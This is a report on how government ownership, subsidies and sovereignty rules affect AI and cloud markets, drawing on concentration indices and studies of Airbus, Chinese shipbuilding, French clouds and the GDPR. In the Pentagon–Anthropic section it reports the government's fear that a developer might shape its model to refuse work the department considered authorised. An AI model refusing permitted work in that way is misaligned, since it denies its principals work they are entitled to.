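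Microsoft's complaint points to a limit of the approach for governments that want domestic providers. AWS has about 28% of the world cloud market, Azure 21% and Google 14%. If a tenth of AWS's and Azure's business moved to Google, the shares would become 25.2%, 18.9% and 18.9%. The three firms' contribution to the HHI would fall from 1,421 to about 1,349. The market would be slightly less concentrated, but European companies would have gained no market share.

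The European Commission makes the same distinction in its proposal for CADA, which describes the DMA as a way to keep the market fair and open, not to promote sovereign services. EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Easier switching gives them a chance to win customers back, but they still need a product those customers prefer. The DMA has the advantage of helping every smaller provider without officials having to choose one.

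### When the state is owner, customer and regulator

A state that owns part of a lab has a financial reason to regulate it gently. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion. If the government held that stake, a delay to a new model that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would reduce the stake's value by about $4.3 billion. A $1 billion fine would reduce it by only about $50 million, and the government would collect the $1 billion. The conflict of interest is therefore strongest when the government decides whether a model may be released.

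Owning shares in one lab also gives a government a reason to be strict with that lab's competitors. Altman's plan for every leading lab to contribute the same share would reduce this problem among those labs, but it would give the government a reason to protect them all from newcomers.

In Europe the roles of owner, customer and regulator are more spread out. The French state owns part of Mistral through Bpifrance, buys its software and certifies clouds that host its models. The Commission, not France, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead Mistral's latest funding round, although the fund's private manager puts some distance between the Commission and the investment. EU telecoms law goes further by requiring governments that own phone companies to separate ownership from regulation, and a similar rule for AI would be a simple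 safeguard. The state investments are too recent to show whether regulators treat state-backed labs more leniently.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can harm a domestic firm more directly by excluding it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

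Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the sequence from the court's opinion:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demands that the company accept all lawful uses by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
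| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at the end of February. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept people responsible for the use of force. On paper, the two companies' limits were therefore quite close. The companies differed mainly over whether a supplier could forbid a use that the law allowed.

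Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation". The judge concluded that it was punishment for Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's views on the use of AI.

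The Washington court considered the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

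The government's argument has some merit. A military that depends on a supplier's consent has the same problem as a European ministry that depends on an American cloud, and a change to a model could affect an operation already under way. But the department could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. Instead, it also barred contractors from using Claude in defence work, and Anthropic lost customers who did not object to its terms.

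The Pentagon may have been trying to keep several suppliers. It had contracts with four labs before the dispute, and by bringing OpenAI onto its classified networks, where it had relied heavily on Claude, it reduced its dependence on one company. On this view OpenAI was a replacement rather than a champion, since Google and xAI could still compete for the work. The exclusion of Anthropic fits this reading less well because it removed a supplier. If the four labs had held equal shares, removing one would have raised the HHI from 2,500 to 3,333. The remaining labs also learned that they could lose more than one contract by insisting on limits, so they may compete on price and quality but be less willing to compete on safeguards.

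Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, sees the designation as part of the government's return to its role as gatekeeper of strategic technology. He argues that open-weight models suit such a government best, because no supplier can withdraw a model that the government already holds. Holding the weights would protect the Pentagon against later changes to the model, but not against refusals the developer trained into it before delivery. The department could remove those by retraining the model, if it had the engineers.

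## Measured effects of state backing and data rules in other industries

Government support for AI labs is too recent for anyone to have measured its long-run effects. Economists have had longer to study government support for aircraft, ships and Chinese manufacturing, and since 2018 they have also been able to measure how Europe's main privacy law affected companies that provide services to websites. In most of these studies, researchers compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, so the results depend heavily on how accurate that estimate is.

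### Airbus and the companies it displaced

Boeing held 60% of the world market for commercial aircraft in 1970 and Douglas another 26%, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. Several European governments founded Airbus in response. By the early 1990s Boeing had just over half of the market for large jets, Airbus about a third and McDonnell Douglas 10–15%. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, had therefore barely fallen, from about 4,300 to a little over 4,000. In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, which left two large producers. A market split equally between two firms has an HHI of 5,000, which is higher than the 1970 figure.

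Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, estimated who gained and lost from Airbus by calibrating a model's costs and demand to reproduce the real market, then running the model again without Airbus. They concluded that Europe would probably earn a positive return on the project, mostly at the expense of American producers. Airlines gained less than one might expect, because a third producer lowers prices through competition but also leaves each firm with fewer aircraft over which to spread its development costs.

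How much airlines gained from Airbus depends on what the market would have looked like without it. They gained a great deal if Boeing would otherwise have had a monopoly, but much less if McDonnell Douglas would also have survived, in which case Europe mainly took profits from a struggling American company. Nobody can observe which would have happened. Airlines seem to have received part of the subsidies through lower prices, since aircraft prices rose by an estimated 3.7% after the United States and Europe agreed in 1992 to limit subsidies.

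Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025) calls Airbus a successful industrial policy and a rare European company that is better than its American rival. Its commercial success is hard to dispute, but taxpayers might still have earned more by investing the money elsewhere. The 1995 simulations could not account for the next 30 years of sales. Airbus is also a single project, remembered because it worked. *Industrial Policy*, by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, examines a century of shipbuilding programmes in Europe, Japan, South Korea and China and finds mixed success, sometimes even when judged only by growth.

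### China's shipbuilding subsidies

China made less than 10% of the world's ships at the start of the century, and in 2006 its five-year plan named shipbuilding a strategic industry. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, studied what the resulting subsidies achieved. Governments seldom publish such subsidies, so the researchers had to infer them:

1. They collected data on individual shipyards' output, capital and characteristics, and on ship prices, from 1998 to 2014.
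2. They estimated what it cost a yard to build a ship, expand or open for business.
3. They treated the unexplained fall in Chinese costs after the policy began as the subsidy, and compared it with costs in Japan and South Korea where they could.
4. They simulated the world industry from 2006 to 2050 with and without each kind of support.

China spent an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) on shipbuilding between 2006 and 2013, when the industry's total revenue was about 1,360 billion yuan. Of that spending, 431 billion went to entry subsidies (such as cheap land for new yards), 156 billion to production subsidies (such as cheap steel and loans to buyers), and 37 billion to cheap long-term loans and tax breaks for investment.

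China's shipbuilding subsidies raised its share of the world market from about 29% to 42%. South Korea's share fell from 48% to 39% and Japan's from 23% to 20%. Only 30% of the extra Chinese production added to world output, and the rest replaced ships that other countries would have built.

As a way to capture profit from foreign rivals, China's shipbuilding subsidies lost money, costing about four times the profit they brought in. By 2013 Chinese shipyards had earned an extra 153 billion yuan in gross profit, while Japanese and South Korean yards had lost 144 billion. Shipowners worldwide gained 290 billion because ships were cheaper, but Chinese owners placed less than 10% of orders.

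The study's main measure of success is the rise in shipyards' lifetime profits per 100 yuan of subsidy. A figure below 100 means the subsidy cost more than the industry gained.

| Simulated policy | Extra profit per 100 yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|
| All the subsidies China used | 18 |
| Entry subsidies only | 32 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
| Production and investment subsidies in the 2006–08 boom | 38 |
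| The same sum in the 2009–13 slump | 70 |
| Support for all firms after 2013 | 37 |
| Support for the 56 most profitable firms after 2013 | 71 |
| Permanent support, steady demand | 47 |
| Temporary support, steady demand | 55 |
| Temporary support for efficient firms, steady demand | 75 |

Entry subsidies for Chinese shipbuilders did badly because they attracted small, high-cost yards that would not otherwise have opened. Between 2006 and 2013, 143 yards entered the industry, compared with 64 in a simulation without subsidies. Firms more efficient than the median received 49% of entry subsidies, compared with 82% of production subsidies. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from 1,200 to below 500. This mostly reflected an excess of inefficient yards, although a lower HHI is normally a sign of healthy competition. The number of active yards fell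 by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

The timing of the subsidies mattered because expanding is expensive when shipyards are already full. In a slump, a subsidy puts idle equipment to work, and the firms still operating tend to be the efficient ones. But China spent 90% of the money during the boom.

After the financial crisis the government stopped new yards from opening. In 2013 it also set an industry standard and put the firms that met it on a "White List", which gave them priority for support. Barwick and colleagues compared the first list with the 56 firms that their model expected to be most profitable, and found 31 firms on both. State-owned companies made up 65% of the government's list and 55% of the model's list. The comparison favours the model's list, because the researchers used the same model to choose the firms and to judge the result. Still, an overlap of little more than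 half suggests that officials had trouble finding the best firms or had other aims.

Counting some of those aims could make the policy look better. The subsidies made more ships available, which lowered freight rates and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, compared with average subsidies of $11.3 billion a year. The $144 billion is the value of the extra goods traded. China's gain from trading them would be much smaller, and the researchers did not estimate it. State yards that build both merchant and naval ships also produced many more warships in those years, but the data are too limited to show that the subsidies were the reason.

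The study's main weakness is how it measures subsidies. If Chinese yards became cheaper around 2006 for another reason, the method would count part of the drop as government money. The long-run figures also depend on a simulation that runs for decades past the end of the data. The ranking of the policies is probably more reliable than any single number, because the same errors would affect most of the estimates.

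### Spreading aid across competing firms

*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) examines whether aid works better when a government divides it among competitors. It uses a yearly census of medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. The main analysis of subsidies covers more than 800,000 observations of domestic firms without majority state ownership. The paper measures performance by total factor productivity, or how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, capital and materials.

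The researchers calculated how evenly the government spread its subsidies within each industry in each city, using the same arithmetic as the HHI. If four firms receive equal shares, the squares of their shares add up to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and dispersion is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If one firm receives everything, dispersion is zero. The researchers left each firm's own subsidy out of that firm's figure, so that a successful company's large grant would not distort its own result.

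Spreading subsidies as widely as possible, rather than giving them all to one firm, was associated with about 4% higher productivity. By this estimate, dividing a subsidy equally among four firms instead of giving it to one would be associated with about 3% higher productivity. The difference was larger for tax breaks, at 9–10%, and for cheap loans, at 6–8%. The estimate for subsidies roughly tripled when the researchers gave more weight to aid for young firms, but did not rise when they gave more weight to aid for large firms.

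This is the most direct evidence against giving all aid to one favoured firm, but cities that spread aid widely may also be better run in other ways that help their firms. The researchers compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between cities but not recent improvements in how they are run. The study is also often cited to support directing aid to industries where competition is already strong. However, the estimated effect of doing this with subsidies was close to zero and not statistically significant, and tariffs seemed to do harm in such industries.

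### Which firms got the money

Since 2007, publicly listed Chinese companies have had to disclose the direct subsidies they receive. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) used these disclosures up to 2018, by which time the annual total had grown from $4 billion to $29 billion. They sorted the subsidies by purpose with Google's BERT language model, and examined which firms received money and how productive those firms became afterwards.

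Less productive firms tended to get more subsidy money, as did larger and more profitable ones. A firm's productivity fell slightly after it received a subsidy. Subsidies the government labelled for research or new equipment did not raise productivity either, and research subsidies did not lead firms to spend more on research. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy and fell the year after, which may mean that some firms hired people temporarily to qualify.

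Interviews with managers and consultants suggest one reason is that many firms hire brokers to find subsidies and write the applications for a share of any money awarded. A company can collect a research grant this way without changing its plans. A government that supports AI start-ups through many small schemes may see the same behaviour.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis "largely descriptive". If officials sent money to firms that were already in trouble, the firms' later decline would look like an effect of the subsidy. The data also leave out cheap loans, tax breaks and unlisted firms. One outside estimate put all direct subsidies to Chinese companies in 2017 at 3.6 times what listed companies reported.

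Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, combined a statistical model of innovation with a comparison of similar subsidised and unsubsidised firms. He found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance in both higher- and lower-technology industries. Chinese facial-recognition firms with police data likewise produced more software, but did not necessarily earn more profit.

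### France's sovereign clouds of 2012

The French government tried to create a single domestic cloud champion to compete with American companies, but the industrial partners fell out, and in 2012 the state backed two. Orange and Thales set up Cloudwatt, and the phone operator SFR and the computer maker Bull set up Numergy. The state promised each company €75 million of its planned €225 million in capital, through Caisse des Dépôts, in return for a third of the shares.

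The two companies had few customers, and their combined sales in 2014 were reportedly below €10 million. Orange took over all of Cloudwatt in 2015, and SFR did the same with Numergy soon afterwards. Orange closed Cloudwatt at the start of 2020. American data centres in France are unlikely to have been the main reason, since Amazon and Microsoft did not open their French cloud regions until the end of 2017 and the beginning of 2018. For about five years before that, Cloudwatt and Numergy could offer French customers local hosting that the two largest American companies could not.

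Splitting the money between two companies did not create the kind of competition that Aghion and colleagues found useful. Both offered basic storage and computing to the same few cautious customers, and neither grew large enough to match the prices or range of American services. The state supplied capital but did not make its own ministries buy from either company. If it had promised orders instead of buying some of the shares, it would have learned much sooner whether anyone wanted the service.

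French companies outside the scheme did better. OVH, which already rented out servers and had complained about the state's subsidised competitors, became Europe's largest cloud provider. Dassault Systèmes, which had left the original project, backed Outscale, whose servers the French finance ministry later used to test Mistral's models. The state had passed over both, much as China left DeepSeek off its list of AI champions.

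This is a case history without a comparison group, so it can't show that state backing caused the failure. Large private companies also gave up on public clouds in those years, including Hewlett-Packard, which closed its own in 2016 despite having far more money and experience than Numergy. The safest conclusion is that €150 million and being based in France were not enough for success.

### What Europe's privacy law did to suppliers

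The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whatever the company's nationality. It is therefore not a sovereignty rule, but it shows what can happen when a law makes customers more careful about who handles their data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and visitor statistics services, that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. A week later, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from suppliers that use personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share.

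Website owners who fear a fine have a reason to keep the supplier with the biggest legal department, so the law may have strengthened two American companies against smaller competitors, some of them European. The cost of sovereignty certificates could have the same effect at the lower levels of the EU's proposed scale, where American companies can compete.

By the end of 2018, both the number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Website owners may have relaxed when regulators issued few fines. The study measured each supplier's share by the number of websites using it, not by revenue. It also can't separate the law's effects from those of other events in the same week, although the sudden change makes a coincidence unlikely.

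*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare its European customers with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. The European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to the American firms. The researchers estimate that the law affected firms as much as a 20% rise in the cost of data would have.

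Some of the reduction in data may be what the law intended, since a firm that deletes personal data it does not need has less to lose in a breach. The figures also come from one provider, so data that a firm moved to a competitor or its own servers could look like a reduction. But the burden fell on the European firms that used the data, and many are the kind of customers a domestic AI company hopes to win.

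Neither study measured a rule that requires firms to store data locally or choose a European-owned provider. A localisation rule would raise costs differently, mainly by limiting the choice of supplier, and it could help domestic providers even while making their customers worse off.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

Governments found it easier to increase output than productivity or profit. China's subsidies built the world's largest shipbuilding industry but returned 18 yuan in profit for every 100 spent. Subsidised listed companies hired more people and subsidised high-technology firms innovated more, but neither group performed better. A ministry that reports its AI champion's model releases or headcount is therefore reporting the results that subsidies produce most reliably, which are weak evidence that the policy was worth its cost.

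Aghion and colleagues found that dispersed aid worked better than concentrated aid, while Barwick and colleagues found that support for selected firms returned almost twice as much as support for all firms. These findings are compatible because the selected group in the second study had 56 shipyards, which still had to compete with one another. Both fit a policy that supports several firms and drops the ones that fall behind. Neither study tested what happens when a government puts most of its money behind one company, so the evidence against a single champion is indirect.

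Findings on aid to new firms conflict. Across Chinese manufacturing, aid to young firms was associated with the largest productivity gains, but in the shipbuilding study, paying new shipyards to open was the most wasteful policy. The young manufacturers were already operating when they received aid, and some weak ones had probably closed by then, whereas the shipyards got help before anyone knew whether they could build ships cheaply. Shipbuilding was also a mature technology, and the researchers found no sign that yards' costs fell with experience, so new yards had little to learn.

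The findings also differ on whether subsidised firms become more productive. In the 1998–2007 data, firms that received a subsidy were about 1% more productive than they would otherwise have been, whereas productivity among listed firms fell slightly in the later period. Unlike the earlier sample, the later one includes large state-owned companies, which received 70% of listed firms' subsidies in 2015. It also begins just before the financial crisis, when many subsidies were used to keep firms open.

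Branstetter and colleagues describe two sets of studies of Innofund, a Chinese grant scheme for small technology companies, that used different methods and reached different results. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched companies that received grants with similar ones that did not, and found that recipients had more patents, higher exports and higher productivity. Wang, Li and Furman used the scheme's internal records to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, and found no effect on survival, patents or venture funding. The second method is usually more convincing, because companies that win grants often have strengths that outsiders cannot see, so matching does not account for them.

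### How far the results carry over to AI

None of these industries is a close match for AI, and they differ from it in ways that affect the lesson.

| Case | What it has in common with AI | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Very high development costs and a few leading firms | A design sells for decades, and airlines cannot download a substitute |
| Chinese shipyards | Heavy state spending during a boom, and strong price competition | Mature technology and hundreds of producers |
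| Chinese manufacturers | Support from many levels of government for competing firms | Mostly modest fixed costs and slower change |
| French clouds | The same kind of service that AI runs on, and the same American rivals | Customers were mainly buying storage and computing, which change more slowly than models |
| Websites' suppliers | A few dominant firms, and legal costs that small firms find harder to bear | A website can replace a supplier in days |

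Supporters of AI champions cite Airbus most often, and its high fixed costs are the best reason to take the comparison seriously. But Europe could wait years for a return on one aircraft, while a state that backs an AI lab has to keep paying for new models.

Fast obsolescence also affects how the shipbuilding study's finding on the length of support applies to AI. Barwick and colleagues found that a subsidy worked best when it lasted three to five years, long enough for yards to build up equipment that they would go on using. AI equipment may be out of date by then, so a lab would have to keep something else from the subsidy, such as skilled staff or loyal customers.

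Most government AI programmes so far began while processors were scarce and engineers' pay was high, which is when a subsidy buys least. A government that waited for a slump would get more processors for its money, but nobody knows when a slump will come, and a country worried about being cut off from foreign AI may not want to wait. Renting some computing power instead of buying it all would leave money for later.

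When Airbus entered the market, airlines that disliked Boeing's prices had no free alternative, but a ministry that dislikes OpenAI's prices can use an open-weight model. This limits both the profits a subsidy could capture from foreign firms and the harm from having no domestic champion. Small labs can also build on open models without paying for pre-training, so a subsidy for new AI companies might waste less than China's subsidies for new shipyards did, provided the companies adapt existing models instead of each training their own.

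## Whether state backing has changed the structure of the AI market

Figures on the AI market go back only to about 2022, but they show large changes since then, including a fall in OpenAI's dominance and the rise of Chinese open-weight models. Most government programmes began after these changes were under way, so it is hard to tell how much any of them contributed.

### How concentrated the markets are

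| What the index measures | Latest HHI | Earlier HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage on OpenRouter, by provider | 1,149 (July 2026) | None |
| Services that run language models, by provider | 2,086 (early 2026) | 4,558 (early 2023) |
| Frontier models released, by developer | About 490 (2025) | Near 500 |
| Frontier models released, by developer's country | 5,539 (January–July 2026) | 2,977 (2023) |
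| Cloud computing worldwide, three largest providers only | 1,293 (third quarter of 2026) | 1,410 (third quarter of 2025) |

Akimitsu calculated the usage index from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider there had 19% of usage, and every other provider had less than 16%.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what companies charge for running language models, gives a higher concentration score of 2,086, which is still less than half the 2023 score. Over those three years OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months, before any state investor owned part of the company. The study calls the market "moderately concentrated", the American label for such a score until 2023. Under the current US threshold of 1,800 the market is highly concentrated, and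 the four largest companies still hold 81% of it.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures concentration by counting the business relationships of companies connected with AI models, and finds an index of 0.036, or 360 on the usual scale. By this measure, concentration in the AI industry rose between December 2022 and June 2026. Every relationship counts the same, whatever the size of the contract, and the researchers expect that revenue shares would give a higher index. A leading company can gain partners while losing market share, so this rise is compatible with the falling index for model services.

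Akimitsu's cloud index of 1,410 equals the sum of the squared market shares of Amazon (29%), Microsoft (20%) and Google (13%), as reported in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* for the third quarter of 2025. The index therefore leaves out every smaller company, though adding Alibaba (4%) and Oracle (3%) would raise it by only 25 points.

A year later the three shares were 26%, 19% and 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*), and their squares add up to 1,293. Amazon lost three points and Google gained three. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, entered the ranking with 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave had 2% each. SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave are all American, and no government tried to make any of them a cloud champion. CoreWeave did receive some public money indirectly, through Canada's support for Cohere.

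### Two countries and everyone else

Companies compete hard to sell models, but nearly all the leading models come from China and the United States. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, and American ones released 68. The rest of the world, including Europe, Canada, Korea and the Gulf, released 17.

The rise in the country index to 5,539 is less certain than it looks, because only 23 models appeared in the first seven months of 2026. The index would be 5,539 if one country had made 16 of them, another 6 and a third 1. If the leading country had made two fewer and the second country two more, it would be about 4,930. The 2025 index is more certain, because the Chinese and American shares alone give about 4,040 and the other 17 models could add at most about 110. Even without the 2026 figure, concentration by country rose by more than 1,000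 points in two years.

Usage on OpenRouter is even more lopsided. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of activity, American developers about 33%, and everyone else roughly 1%. The Chinese share was 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% at times in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, which reports a joint study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By mid-April 2026 Chinese models had 52% of the tokens going to the nine largest vendors, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026).

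### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models, and many use it to write software. Dataconomy reports that programming grew from 11% to more than half of the service's tokens during 2025. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, companies with their own OpenAI or Anthropic contracts, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. The last group matters for Mistral because most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts.

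OpenRouter's figures also count tokens, which vary a lot in price. CodeSOTA notes that tokens from premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If every American token on OpenRouter cost ten times as much as a Chinese one, the Chinese models' 66% of tokens would be about 17% of spending:

66 ÷ (66 + 33 × 10) ≈ 17%.

If American models cost 30 times as much as Chinese ones, Chinese models would earn about 6% of the revenue. Their actual share is probably higher because some American models are cheap, but a country can still lead in tokens while earning only a small part of the revenue. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own income per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models. Some developer tools have also given Chinese models away for limited periods, which raises their token counts without any sale.

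Surveys of companies have other gaps. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) compares two common sources of data on Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, put Anthropic's share of companies' use of AI models through programming interfaces at 32%. About one in four customers of the corporate-card company Ramp paid for an Anthropic subscription in March 2026. These figures measure different things in different groups of companies, though they look similar. Nobody publishes worldwide AI spending by provider, which would show how much goes to state-backed firms.

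### How far behind the champions are

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier (Sharecast, 2026). Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* estimates that OpenAI reached $20 billion in 2025, up 233% in a year. Mistral's revenue therefore rose from about 0.3% of OpenAI's to about 2%. But the gap between them widened from about $6 billion to nearly $20 billion, which leaves OpenAI with more to spend on its next model.

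*Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in April Mistral forecast revenue of $80 million a month by the end of 2026, or $960 million a year. Sacra put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion in March, about 31 times as much. The Anthropic figure includes money that passes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft when they resell its models, which makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is.

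Cohere told investors that its annualised revenue reached about $240 million in 2025, before it agreed to take over Aleph Alpha. Revenue is a poor measure of Abu Dhabi's Falcon models, because a government research institute makes them and gives the weights away.

The champions also trail on benchmarks. In August 2026 every French, Canadian and Gulf model scored below South Korea's Motif 3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Motif 3 was far behind the best American and Chinese models. Mistral has since released Large 4, and Mensch said in October that the company would catch up with the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Companies often make such forecasts, and the American labs will also release new models in that time.

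French observers have described Mistral as changing its business rather than catching up. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* says the company has clearly fallen behind in the race for language models but may have found a market elsewhere. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* attributes the lag to a lack of computing power and funding, and says the company now grows by selling sovereignty guarantees. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC.

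Direct spending by the French state explains little of Mistral's growth. The state spent roughly €18 million a year on AI between 2023 and 2025. Even if all of it had gone to Mistral, it would equal only about 5% of the company's annualised revenue in early 2026. The state may have helped more by being a customer Mistral could cite to win others. But private demand for a supplier outside American control could also have grown without any French policy, because American tariffs and sanctions gave companies a reason to seek one.

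### Competition inside China's closed market

China's AI industry is protected, but its companies have still competed fiercely on price. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu all train their own large models. In May 2024 ByteDance priced its main model about 99% below what it said was the industry norm. Within a week Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model by 97% and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

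Chinese models are also cheap abroad. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's stronger V4-Pro cost about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5 and had similar benchmark results. Qwen has passed a billion downloads and replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded open model family, while Llama has fallen below 1% of usage on OpenRouter. American open-weight models have therefore lost more ground to Chinese models than American proprietary models have.

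Beijing's policies may have helped Chinese labs by lowering their costs through state funds and cheap electricity. But American limits on chip exports also gave the labs a strong reason to make their models cheaper to run. Protection can't explain why a programmer in Berlin, who can choose any model, chooses Qwen. At most, it gave the labs a large home market in which to improve.

If policy did matter in China, it seems to have worked by leaving many firms to compete. That fits the finding that Chinese manufacturers did better where cities spread their subsidies across firms, although there is no comparison group for testing this explanation in the chatbot market.

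### Europe's cloud share stopped falling

European providers more than tripled their cloud sales in Europe between 2017 and 2024, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). But the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, so their share fell from 29% to about 15%, where it has stayed since 2022. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each had 2% of the market. In 2024 European providers together sold about €9 billion of cloud services, less than the roughly €10 billion that American providers invest in Europe each quarter.

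European providers' flat share could mean either that sovereignty policies did nothing or that they stopped a decline. If these providers had kept losing 2.8 points a year, as they did on average from 2017 to 2022, they would have had under 7% by 2025. Their losses would probably have slowed anyway, since the customers easiest to lose leave first. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy, says European providers have mostly settled into serving customers with "specific local needs", sometimes as partners of the big American companies. Some of those needs come from laws and security certificates, so policy may have helped keep these customers.

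The 15% figure also seems to come from Synergy's July 2025 count, which predates most of the purchases now getting attention. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four sovereign-cloud contracts to groups led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom and Belgium's Proximus, and to Germany's StackIT and France's Scaleway. According to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), the Dutch government has signed a framework agreement with StackIT, and Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters have added sovereignty requirements to their purchasing.

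These contracts are small compared with the market. The Commission's contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, or €30 million a year, which is about 0.04% of what Europeans were on course to spend on cloud services in 2025. But Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports that demand for Nextcloud's office and file-sharing software has grown fivefold since President Trump's second term began, and that demand for T-Systems' sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. The companies supplied these figures, and "demand" can include enquiries that never lead to a sale.

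Many customers say they would like to move away from American cloud providers. In a 2026 survey by Bitkom, a German industry association, 85% of companies thought Germany was too dependent on them, according to the *Bitkom Cloud Report 2026* by OpenCloud, which sells an alternative. But moving is expensive, and the American services offer more. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026) describes the European alternatives as growing but still a fraction of the size of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

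American cloud sales are still rising. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google compared with a year earlier, and the world market grew by 55%. At that rate, a European provider has to increase its sales by 55% a year to keep its share of the world market. These figures are worldwide totals, so they cannot show whether American companies grew more slowly in countries with strict sovereignty rules.

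Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects governments and companies worldwide to spend $80 billion on sovereign cloud infrastructure in 2026, up from $59 billion, and expects this spending to move 20% of current workloads from global to local providers. The 36% increase in spending would be slower than the growth of the cloud market as a whole, so sovereign cloud sales could rise sharply each year while their share of the market fell. This comparison is rough because the two growth rates come from firms that define the market differently.

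### Whose customers a champion takes

If Europe's policies did produce a large cloud or AI company, the market could become more or less concentrated, depending on where that company's customers came from. Suppose three hyperscalers hold 30%, 25% and 15% of a market, a champion holds 2%, and many tiny firms share the remaining 28%. The champion then grows to 17%.

| | Before | Champion takes share from hyperscalers | Champion takes share from small firms |
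|---|---|---|---|
| Largest hyperscaler | 30% | 23.6% | 30% |
| Second hyperscaler | 25% | 19.6% | 25% |
| Third hyperscaler | 15% | 11.8% | 15% |
| Champion | 2% | 17% | 17% |
| Small firms together | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| HHI | About 1,750 | About 1,370 | About 2,040 |

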